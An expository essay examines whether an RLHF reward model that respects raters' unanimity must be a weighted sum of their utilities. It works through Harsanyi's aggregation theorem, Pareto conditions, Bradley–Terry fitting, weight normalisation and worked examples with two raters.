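# Must a reward model that respects raters' unanimity be a weighted sum of their preferences?

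## Raters, reward models and the three meanings of "linear"

A reward model is a function that assigns a number, the reward, to each response a language model might give to a prompt. Developers fit the function to the judgements of raters, who compare responses (much of the literature calls them annotators, labellers or voters), and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters disagree, so a single reward has to represent many people who want different things. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one.

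In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published the theory's best-known argument for adding preferences up. He proved that if every person and the group maximise expected utility, and the group never contradicts a unanimous judgement about gambles, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the personal utilities. If this applied to reward models, a designer who wants to respect unanimity would have little to decide except the weights. That conclusion depends on whether the theorem does apply and whether the designer should accept its premises.

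*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies prompts on which raters disagreed in two datasets of human ratings. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Suppose one rater, Ada, prefers the long answer and another, Ben, prefers the short one. Their labels contradict each other, but the reward model must give each answer a single number. If the long answer gets the higher number, the model follows Ada's preference over Ben's. If the numbers are equal, the model treats the answers as equally good, which neither rater believes. A reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is therefore a rule for aggregating preferences, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) puts it, whether or not anybody designed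 it as one.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, in as much detail as the raters care about. In the simplest reading, the outcomes are the responses. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Language models sample their responses, so for a given prompt a policy (the model's rule for responding) is a lottery over responses. For lotteries p and q, the mixture αp + (1−α)q is the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to q otherwise.

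In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person ranks lotteries by expected utility exactly when the person's preferences obey four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first, or both. No pair leaves the person without a verdict.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Preferences do not run in circles.
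- Independence: the person prefers p to q exactly when they prefer αp + (1−α)r to αq + (1−α)r, for any r and any α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, changes nothing.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse. Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed.

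People have disputed these axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, for example, that many philosophers think rationality does not require completeness, since a person may have no view on some pair. But anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility function u such that p is at least as good as q exactly when the expectation of u under p is at least its expectation under q.

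That function can be multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant without changing the ranking of lotteries it represents. Suppose Ada could also get a third response, a refusal to answer, which she likes least. We can set her utility for the long answer to 1 and for the refusal to 0. Her utility for the short answer then depends on which gamble between the long answer and the refusal she finds exactly as good as getting the short answer for sure. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the long answer, her utility for the short answer is 0.7. If we had chosen 105 for the long answer and 5 for the refusal, the short answer would get 75, and she would rank every lottery the same way. Squaring the original utilities would change her ranking, because the short answer would drop to 0.49 while the gamble she finds equally good would stay at 0.7.

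This matters when someone adds two people's utilities. Suppose Ben's utilities are 1 for the short answer, 0.5 for the long one and 0 for the refusal. Adding the two raters' utilities gives 1.5 for the long answer and 1.7 for the short one, so the short answer wins. Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, but the totals become 10.5 and 8, and the long answer wins. The axioms don't determine which scale is right, and the weights in a weighted sum have meaning only relative to the scales. The weights can even be absorbed into the utility functions, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) point out in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*.

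### What counts as respecting unanimity

Economists name unanimity conditions after Vilfredo Pareto, and four of these conditions matter for reward models. The aggregate here is the single preference, utility or reward that represents the raters as a group.

| Condition | Compares | If every rater … | … then the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | two lotteries | is indifferent between them | is indifferent too |
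| Pareto preference | two lotteries | finds the first at least as good | finds it at least as good |
| Strong Pareto | two lotteries | finds the first at least as good | finds it at least as good, and strictly better if at least one rater does |
| Pareto over responses | two responses | strictly prefers the first | gives it the higher reward |

Pareto indifference is the weakest of the three conditions on lotteries. Pareto preference, applied in both directions, implies it, and so does strong Pareto, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) deliberately assumes only Pareto indifference, because it allows the aggregate to go against one person's preference when everyone else is indifferent. Strong Pareto forbids this, but Pitis suggests this may be right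 if that person is a sociopath.

Papers on reward modelling mostly use the last condition in the table. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls it Pareto optimality and defines it over rankings of responses, without lotteries. Strong Pareto implies this condition, because a response is a lottery with all its probability on one outcome. The condition does not imply strong Pareto, as the necklace case shows.

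Suppose the model could also give a middling answer of about 150 words. Ada's utility for it is 0.75, a little above the short answer, and Ben's is 0.6, a little above the long one. Ada and Ben disagree about every pair among the long, middling and short answers and agree only that the refusal is worst, so Pareto over responses allows a reward to rank those three in any order. A reward of 1 for the middling answer, 0 for the long and short ones and −1 for the refusal satisfies it. A policy that flips a fair coin between the long and short answers gives Ada an expected utility of 0.85 and Ben 0.75, so both prefer it to the middling answer. But the coin's expected reward is 0 and the middling answer's is 1, so this reward ranks a lottery below a response that both raters like less, even though it satisfies Pareto over responses.

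Harsanyi's theorem relies on judgements about lotteries, so showing that a training method satisfies or violates Pareto over responses does not show whether it satisfies the theorem's premise.

### From comparisons to a policy

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which starts with comparisons. For a prompt x, a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. If raters rank several responses instead, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. Each label records a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻.

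Next comes a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the labels to a reward r. The probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training then looks for the parameters θ of the reward model that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

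$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big).$$

Each term is small when the winner's reward is well above the loser's, and large when the order is wrong.

Let d be the reward of the long answer minus the reward of the short one. With only Ada's and Ben's contradictory labels, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d), which is smallest at d = 0, so the two answers get equal rewards. If three raters out of four side with Ada, the best fit has σ(d) = 0.75, so d is about 1.1. Zhang and colleagues report that developers often take a majority vote before training, which replaces the four labels with one and removes Ben's dissent from the data. The loss then keeps falling as d grows, and only the need to fit other comparisons, or the limits of training, keeps d finite.

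The statistical interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model treats every label as a noisy measurement of one underlying reward. Ge and colleagues object that this suits people who are estimating a common truth, but raters can legitimately disagree because they hold different values. When they do, the same formula works as a voting rule. Under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative.

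However the disagreement gets resolved, what comes out is one scalar reward for every pair of prompt and response, including the many that no rater has seen. The last step trains the language model against it. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and π_base is the model before this stage of training. (Many papers write β for the weight of the penalty; in the notation of Halpern and colleagues it is the inverse of that weight, so a larger β means a looser leash.) In the ideal case the solution is a simple reweighting: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr).

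That exponential can turn a modest lead into near-unanimity. Suppose the base model gives the long and short answers equally often, and raters prefer the long one three to one, which produces a reward gap of 1.1. With β = 1, the trained policy also favors the long answer three to one. With β = 5, it favors the long answer 243 to 1.

Without the penalty, the objective is the expected value of r under a lottery over responses. The reward therefore plays the role of the aggregate's utility function in the theory above, which is why Harsanyi's theorem seems to apply to it.

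### Three claims that share a word

People working on this question use "linear" for three different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

In welfare economics, linear aggregation means that the aggregate's utility is a weighted sum of the personal utilities plus a constant:

$$u_0(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + \dots + w_n u_n(x) + b.$$

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) uses the phrase in this sense. The weights may differ between people but must not depend on the outcome x. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) invokes Harsanyi to justify this kind of target for RLHF, the average of the users' utilities. It adds in a footnote that its utilities are over definite outcomes, whereas those in Harsanyi's theorem are over lotteries.

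In machine learning, a linear reward is usually linear in features. A vector of numbers φ(y) describes each response, and the reward is the inner product ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ with a parameter vector θ. The features can come from a language model with its final layer removed, so that only θ remains to be learned. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows how restrictive linearity can be, using an example with three responses and a single feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive θ ranks the responses from highest value to lowest and a negative θ does the reverse, so only two of the six possible strict rankings are available. If the feature is length, no linear reward can put the medium-length response first.

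The two claims are independent. Suppose the features are length and politeness, which vary separately, and both raters care only about length. A reward that counts only politeness is linear in features, but no weights on the two raters produce it. Or suppose the only feature is length and both raters like medium-length answers best. The sum of their utilities is a weighted sum, but it isn't linear in length. Aouad and colleagues study a case where a weighted sum is also linear in features. If every user's utility is linear in the same features, then any weighted sum of those utilities is too (apart from the constant), and its parameter vector is the average of the users' parameter vectors, using the same weights.

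McCarthy and colleagues use "linear" in the most abstract sense, to describe a map between vector spaces. They allow a person's utility to be a vector instead of a single number. Their example is someone who can only roughly compare fame with love and values either infinitely more than money, a preference that no single number captures. The vectors belong to a partially ordered vector space, which means that they can be added and scaled as usual but some pairs have no ranking. Aggregation is a linear map from all the personal vectors to a vector for the group. When there are finitely many raters and every utility, including the group's, is an ordinary number, this map is a weighted sum.

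When we ask whether a reward model that respects unanimity must be linear, "linear" means a weighted sum of the raters' preferences. A finding about rewards that are linear in features is only indirectly relevant, through what it implies about the rewards a real model can represent.

### Disagreement about worth and about consequences

So far the outcomes have been the responses themselves, and the probabilities have come from the model's own sampling, so raters could disagree only about how good each response is. But people often judge a response by what it will lead to. Another prompt that Zhang and colleagues list asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response answers that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other describes some methods.

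Ada might reject the second response because she thinks hurting an animal is wrong even when it works, while Ben thinks mild force is fine if it works. They would then disagree in values, because they attach different utilities to the same outcome. But they might equally well both want no animal to get hurt and disagree in their beliefs about which outcomes will follow. Ada might expect the list to encourage owners to hit their pets, while Ben expects it to steer owners who would have hit them anyway towards something gentler.

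Rater i judges response y by the sum over outcomes o of pᵢ(o | y)·uᵢ(o), where pᵢ is the rater's probability for the outcome given the response and represents their beliefs, while uᵢ represents their values. A comparison label records only which of two such sums is larger, so Ada's vote against the list is the same in both stories.

The probabilities in the theory may be personal degrees of belief, or objective chances as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes both readings. Pitis warns that Harsanyi's theorem tacitly assumes that all the individuals and the aggregate use the same probabilities.

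Without that assumption, even agreement becomes harder to interpret. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group voting on an amendment. Some members want it to pass, some want it to fail, and each camp believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. Everyone would therefore support a two-thirds rule, because everyone expects to win. Economists call this spurious unanimity, which means that people agree on a choice because their conflicting values and beliefs happen to cancel out.

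There are four competing views on what a reward model should do with its raters' preferences: add them up with fixed weights, leave some choices unranked, combine them with a nonlinear rule, or override even unanimous raters when they agree only because they expect different consequences.

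## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for a weighted sum

The case for adding up raters' preferences depends on which unanimity condition the aggregate satisfies. Suppose n raters and the aggregate all maximise expected utility over a finite set of responses, with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the raters and u₀ (the reward) for the aggregate. We want to know whether u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b for some weights w₁, …, wₙ and constant b.

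- Pareto indifference holds exactly when such weights exist. They may have any sign.
- Pareto preference holds exactly when we can choose weights that are all zero or positive.
- Strong Pareto holds exactly when we can choose weights that are all positive.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, add that the weights are unique exactly when the raters' utilities are affinely independent (below, just "independent"), which means that no rater's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Without independence, a reward has many sets of weights. For example, if a third rater's utility u₃ equals u₁ + u₂, then u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃ are the same reward, even though the second formula gives the third rater a negative weight. This is why the statement about strong Pareto has to be that we *can choose* positive weights, as Hosoya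 (2023) points out in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*.

### The proof

The proof works with differences between lotteries. Subtract lottery q from lottery p, response by response, and you get a list d of changes in probability that sum to zero. Moving from q to p changes rater i's expected utility by

$$L_i(d) = \sum_y d(y)\,u_i(y),$$

so rater i is indifferent exactly when Lᵢ(d) = 0. Conversely, any nonzero list that sums to zero is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries: rescale it until the positive entries sum to 1, and read those entries as p and the sizes of the negative ones as q.

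Pareto indifference means that whenever L₁(d), …, Lₙ(d) are all zero, L₀(d) is zero too. If two changes d and d′ give every rater the same gain, then d − d′ gives every rater a gain of zero. It therefore gives the aggregate a gain of zero as well, so the aggregate gains as much from d as from d′. This means the aggregate's gain depends only on the list of the raters' gains. The dependence is linear because all the L's are linear, and a linear function of n numbers is a weighted sum of them, so L₀ = w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ. (If some combinations of gains never occur, we can extend the function to them in more than one way, which is why the weights can be non-unique.) Applying this equation to the change that moves all the probability from one response to another shows that u₀ − (w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ) has the same value, b, at every response.

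The weights can be chosen to be non-negative because of Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. It states that either L₀ is a combination of L₁, …, Lₙ with non-negative weights, or some change d has Lᵢ(d) ≥ 0 for every rater and L₀(d) < 0, but not both. Geometrically, the non-negative combinations form a cone. If L₀ lies outside the cone, a flat surface through the origin separates them, and d is perpendicular to that surface. No rater considers such a change worse, but it lowers the aggregate. Pareto preference forbids this, so non-negative weights must exist.

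Strong Pareto takes one more application of the lemma. Fix a rater i. No change may leave every rater at least as well off, and rater i better off, while L₀(d) ≤ 0. Put differently, whenever L₁(d), …, Lₙ(d) and −L₀(d) are all non-negative, −Lᵢ(d) is non-negative too. By Farkas's lemma, −Lᵢ is then a non-negative combination of L₁, …, Lₙ and −L₀. Rearranged, that gives

$$c\,L_0 = L_i + a_1L_1 + \dots + a_nL_n, \qquad c, a_1, \dots, a_n \ge 0.$$

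If c is positive, dividing by it gives non-negative weights with a positive one for rater i. If c is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so adding its coefficients to the non-negative weights we already have leaves the reward unchanged and makes rater i's weight positive. Repeating this for each rater gives n sets of weights, and every weight in their average is positive. The converses hold because a sum with positive weights rises whenever one term rises and none falls.

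*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) assumed only Pareto indifference and used a different argument. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a simple version. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get their favourite or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets their favourite and which gets a coconut. Each person faces the same odds in both lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the lotteries are equally good. If the value of both getting coconuts is set at zero, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

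This argument assumes that people's outcomes can be freely recombined. The philosopher Michael Resnik spotted the assumption in 1983, but Harsanyi didn't state it until 1992. It is harmless when the outcomes are fruit. For a reward model, it would mean that for any two responses there is another that Ada likes exactly as much as the first and Ben likes exactly as much as the second. Ada and Ben read the same text, so there is no guarantee that such a response exists. The theorem doesn't need this assumption. In the 1980s, Peter Fishburn, Kim Border and others published proofs that don't use it, although the weights may then not be unique. By 1994 there were enough proofs that Philippe Mongin's paper *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* just referred readers to surveys of them.

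### A reward that takes the minimum

Suppose a designer worries about serving one rater badly, and so rewards each response by the utility of whichever rater likes it least.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| y4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

This reward satisfies Pareto over responses, because whenever both raters prefer one response to another, the smaller of their two utilities goes up.

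For y1, y2 and y3 alone, the reward equals 2 − 2u₁ − 2u₂. So it is a weighted sum, and Pareto indifference holds, but each rater has a weight of −2. An even mix of y1 and y2 gives both raters an expected utility of 0.5, and y3 gives them 0.4, so both prefer the mix. But the mix has an expected reward of 0 and y3 has a reward of 0.4, so a policy that maximises this reward will choose y3 over the mix.

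Adding y4 breaks Pareto indifference too. The formula 2 − 2u₁ − 2u₂ would give y4 a reward of −1.2 instead of 0.8, and no other weights work either, because two lotteries that both raters value equally have different expected rewards. An even mix of y1 and y2 is worth 0.5 to each rater, as is a mix of 75% y3 and 25% y4, but the expected reward is 0 for the first mix and 0.5 for the second.

The designer could instead take the minimum of the raters' expected utilities under the whole policy, which would score both mixes at 0.5. But this aggregate doesn't maximise expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

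### When the premise constrains anything

With three responses, Pareto indifference held only vacuously. No two different lotteries over y1, y2 and y3 give both raters the same expected utilities, so the raters are never both indifferent between two different lotteries.

This generalises to m responses and n independent raters. Differences between lotteries over the responses form a space of m − 1 dimensions, since their entries must sum to zero. Requiring each rater to be indifferent removes one dimension per rater, which leaves m − 1 − n. With fewer than n + 2 responses, no dimensions remain, and any reward is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities for some choice of weights.

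*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves the same point with a matrix that has a row for each rater, a row of ones for the constant, and a column for each response. If the rows span the whole space, they can be combined to produce any reward. Otherwise, some column is a combination of the others. In the example, the column for y4 is twice y1 plus twice y2 minus three times y3. Moving the negative term to the other side and dividing by four gives the two mixes that revealed the problem with the minimum.

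A language model can give far more responses to a prompt than any developer has raters, so Pareto indifference does restrict the reward over the full set. But a check on four responses with three independent raters will never find a violation, however the reward treats the raters. Pareto preference is more useful here. If the raters' utilities are independent, some change in the lottery always makes every rater better off, and the aggregate can fail to prefer that change, as it did with y1, y2 and y3.

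If the raters are exact opposites, with u₂ = −u₁, any weighted sum becomes (w₁ − w₂)u₁ plus a constant. (Ada and Ben are such a pair if the only options are the long and short answers about the necklaces.) Weights of 2 and 1 give the first rater's ranking, weights of 1 and 2 give the second's, and equal weights rank all options equally. All three aggregates satisfy strong Pareto.

The premise's only remaining requirement is that the aggregate be indifferent between outcomes whenever both raters are. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* discusses an example from the economist John Weymark in which one person wants a certain outcome and the other wants to avoid it. If that outcome doesn't happen, neither cares which of two others does. An aggregate whose only preference is for one of those two outcomes violates Pareto indifference.

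The unanimity premise requires the aggregate to follow the raters only when they agree, so disagreement among them is not evidence against it. A counterexample would be a case where the raters agree but the aggregate should go against them. Differences in values alone don't produce such a case, although differences in the consequences raters expect might.

### The argument reaches AI alignment

People interested in AI alignment were discussing the theorem well before developers trained chatbots on ratings. Users of the forum LessWrong were citing the post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* in January 2013. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Later posts that link to the CEV post include *Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations* (2018)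 and *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2022).

The post replaces Pareto indifference with two other axioms. The first is that if every person prefers A to B, the AI does too. The second is that there is at least one pair, C and D, such that every person prefers C to D. Together they imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. Then everyone prefers a lottery with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of C to one with a 99% chance of B and a 1% chance of D, so the AI must as well. The same holds if the 1% is replaced by any smaller positive chance. By continuity, the AI can't prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't prefer A to B either, so it must be indifferent between them.

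The post's author thinks such a pair almost always exists, because almost any finite collection of utility functions is linearly independent. But u and 1 − u are usually linearly independent too, even though they represent exactly opposed preferences. The utilities must therefore be linearly independent together with the constant function, which is impossible for n raters over n or fewer responses. The claim is plausible for all of humanity choosing among possible futures, but it can easily fail for a large pool of raters and a handful of responses.

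The argument is against people who want the AI to value equality in addition to what individuals want. An AI with a separate term for equality may make a choice that is worse for everyone. The minimum reward does this when it picks y3 over the mix of y1 and y2.

Some commenters disagree. One gives the example of two agents, one that wants the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a fight. An AI that leaves neither worse off than the fight would has to flip a coin between paperclips and staples, and has to rank the coin flip above both certain outcomes. No expected-utility maximiser can do that, because it never ranks a lottery above the best outcome in it. The objection is to the assumption that the aggregate maximises expected utility, so anyone who accepts it can keep the unanimity premise and reject the weighted sum.

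Another commenter asked why the mere possibility of overruling everyone should settle the matter, and how likely and how harmful that would be. The author replied that one could patch a nonlinear AI with a rule to do whatever is best for everybody whenever such an option exists, but that the patched AI would no longer maximise expected utility.

### Rewards that nearly respect unanimity

Suppose a reward can violate unanimity by at most a small number ε, meaning that whenever every rater finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, the expected reward of p is at least that of q minus ε. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that this holds exactly when some weighted sum with non-negative weights stays within ε/2 of the reward everywhere. A parallel result covers Pareto indifference and weights of any sign. If the utilities are continuous and the set of lotteries is compact,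 as it is with finitely many responses, the distance from the reward to the nearest non-negative weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation.

For the four responses above, the largest violation is 0.5, the gap in reward between a mix of y1 and y2 and a mix of y3 and y4 that both raters find equally good. The nearest weighted sum should therefore be 0.25 away. That sum is 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 0.25, which gives the responses 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.55, each off by 0.25. This error is large on a scale that runs from 0 to 0.8, and it puts y1 above y3, reversing their order under the minimum.

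Training can magnify the difference. Suppose a base model gives y1 and y3 equally often, and the KL-penalised objective has β = 5. Training on the minimum gives a policy that produces y3 7.4 times as often as y1, while training on the nearest weighted sum gives one that produces y1 1.6 times as often as y3. An approximately linear reward can therefore lead to quite a different policy from its linear approximation, unless ε is small compared with 1/β.

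The result still assumes that the raters and the aggregate maximise expected utility, and relaxes only the unanimity condition. Its ε is in the units of the reward, so doubling the reward doubles ε. If ε is as large as the reward's range, the result is trivial, because a constant is then close enough. Relaxing strong Pareto in the same simple way doesn't guarantee that all weights are strictly positive, so the paper adds a further condition on sequences of lotteries.

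### Whether the sum measures welfare

A developer who trains a model on a weighted sum of raters' utilities might claim that it maximises its users' total welfare. Amartya Sen objected when Harsanyi made the same inference. A person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent which gambles the person would accept, but they needn't measure how well off the person is. In Sen's view, the theorem shows that the objective is linear in these utilities, which is not enough to establish utilitarianism.

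In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example of what can go wrong, each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them averse to gambling with it. Total well-being is the same whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. The weighted sum here expresses prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

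Weymark raised a related worry, that the linearity may be an artefact. If we replace each person's utility and the aggregate utility with their exponentials, no ranking of the options changes, but u₀ = u₁ + u₂ becomes v₀ = v₁ × v₂. If both formulas represent the same preferences, the fact that one of them is a sum may have no significance.

There is a fairly good reason to favor a particular scale for a reward model, since training takes the *expectation* of the reward. Replacing the reward with its exponential will in general train a different policy. The reward's scale is therefore part of what the developer chooses, up to a shift and (without the KL penalty) a positive multiple. Someone who only wants to respect unanimous preferences over lotteries can accept everything Sen and Weymark say. Their objection applies when the developer also describes the result as welfare.

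Harsanyi dismissed Sen's objection, replying that Sen would have us maximise the utilitarian sum while choosing words that hide the fact. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi plainly missed Sen's point but had good reasons to. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out a single numerical scale. People could tell which of two outcomes was better for someone, but the meaning of "well-being" didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague quantity precise, rather than confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity.

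Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with a proof. They imagine a utilitarian who assigns each person a welfare number, comparable across people, and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of those numbers. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of the people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and by construction it also follows the sum of their welfare numbers. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, two additive formulas for the same ranking can differ only by scale and constants. So each person's welfare is a rescaled version of that person's utility, and any other aggregate that meets Harsanyi's conditions is a weighted sum of welfare.

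In the main version, "rich enough" means that the outcomes form a connected continuum over which people's welfare varies independently. A second version, for lotteries, requires that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about extending the ranking. That assumption is false in the square-root example. No ranking that adds up well-being can also be a weighted sum of its square roots, so if people are averse to risking their own well-being, the old-fashioned utilitarian can't meet Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognise that a critic can reject the assumption by rejecting those conditions, but Sen's objection didn't challenge the conditions.

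Hosoya finds a similar coincidence when comparing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with a measure of strength of preference, which is built from judgements about whether one improvement is greater than another. An earlier theorem gives a weighted sum for the second measure too. If both theorems apply to the same society, the two measures must coincide for everyone. Because the measures seem unrelated, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. The setting is also demanding, because for any list of outcomes, one per person, there must be a single outcome that each person finds exactly as good as their own entry. The four-response example doesn't meet this condition, since nothing in it gives both raters a utility of 1.

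### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist, but it doesn't help you choose them when building a reward from raters' preferences, because every set of positive weights satisfies strong Pareto. Greaves rejects Sen's criticism of Harsanyi but accepts this one, agreeing that the theorem could at most support *weighted* utilitarianism. The forum post's author relied on the same freedom to choose weights when a commenter brought up utility monsters, beings that get so much more utility than anyone else that they would claim all the resources. The author answered that multiplying a monster's utility by a small enough coefficient prevents this. That works, but the choice of coefficient then determines how resources are divided.

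One way to get equal weights is to add an impartiality principle, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, this implies that everyone's utility is the same function of well-being, up to a constant, and the aggregate is then an unweighted sum. But to apply the principle, you have to know when Ada and Ben are equally well off. Harsanyi thought that anyone who follows his axioms acts as if they had made such comparisons, whether or not they have the facts to make them properly.

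Another way is to normalise. Set each rater's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then add. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives two versions of this rule. Both treat people alike, satisfy strong Pareto and maximise expected utility. Two further conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work would be attractive: that the ranking of the available options not depend on preferences about unavailable ones, and that it not depend on which other options are available. No rule can have all of these properties. Weaken the last condition, and you normalise over the menu, the options currently available. Weaken the other, and you normalise over every option that is possible in the setting. (The proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, and with fewer than 2n + 1 other rules satisfy the axioms too.)

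Ada and Ben show how much this matters. Their utilities for the long answer, the short one and a refusal were 1, 0.7 and 0 for Ada and 0.5, 1 and 0 for Ben. Add a short answer in French, which Ada likes as much as the short one in English and Ben, who can't read it, likes no better than a refusal. Normalising over the menu gives these totals:

| Menu | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long, short | 1 | 1 |
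| Long, short, refusal | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Long, short, French | 1.5 | 1 |

Neither rater's preferences have changed, but the outcome goes from a tie to a win for the short answer, then to a win for the long one. Normalising over all four options gives 1.5 and 1.7 every time. An ordinary reward model scores a response independently of the alternatives, so it can't implement the menu-based rule unless the menu for each prompt stays fixed.

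The paper's opening example also seems to favour the wider normalisation. Four children get 1001 toys under one option and 1000 under another, while a fifth child dies under the first and is cured under the second. If we normalise over only those two options, each child has one unit at stake, so the first option wins by four to one. If we also include outcomes where any one of the other four dies instead, one extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales. The drawback is that a rater's weight in everyday matters then depends on the most extreme things they can imagine. If Ben dreads some possible response far more than Ada dreads anything, his normalised preferences about necklaces count for less.

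A last condition links the weights across different pools of raters. Suppose a developer builds one aggregate from one pool, another from a second pool with no members in common, and a third from everybody in both. It would be odd if both pools' aggregates ranked p above q and the combined one did not. The condition rules this out, and also requires the combined aggregate to rank p above q when one pool's aggregate does and the other ranks them equally. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, use Farkas's lemma to show that each combined aggregate must then be a weighted average of the two it came from. If the raters' preferences are varied enough, and all of them agree on at least one direction of improvement, then each rater has the same positive weight in every pool. A developer who gives Ada twice Ben's weight in one pool has to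 do so in every pool that includes them both, but a ratio of ten to one would also satisfy the condition.

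## The same argument for policies trained by reinforcement learning

One of Harsanyi's premises is that the aggregate maximises expected utility. You can reasonably reject this for a group, as the commenter with the paperclips and staples did. But reinforcement learning seems to satisfy this premise automatically, since the trainer maximises the expectation of a single reward (leaving aside the KL penalty for now). You would then only need to accept Pareto indifference for the weighted sum to follow.

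Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version of this result for tasks with many steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total discounted reward. For a chatbot that answers once, the state is the prompt, the action is the response and the value is the expected reward.

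Suppose each of k raters has a reward function Rᵢ, which gives every policy π a value Jᵢ(π). An objective is a rule that turns these k values into an ordering of all the policies. The theorem is that if any scalar Markovian reward produces the same ordering, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. The weights can have any sign, because an objective doesn't have to favour policies that are better for every rater.

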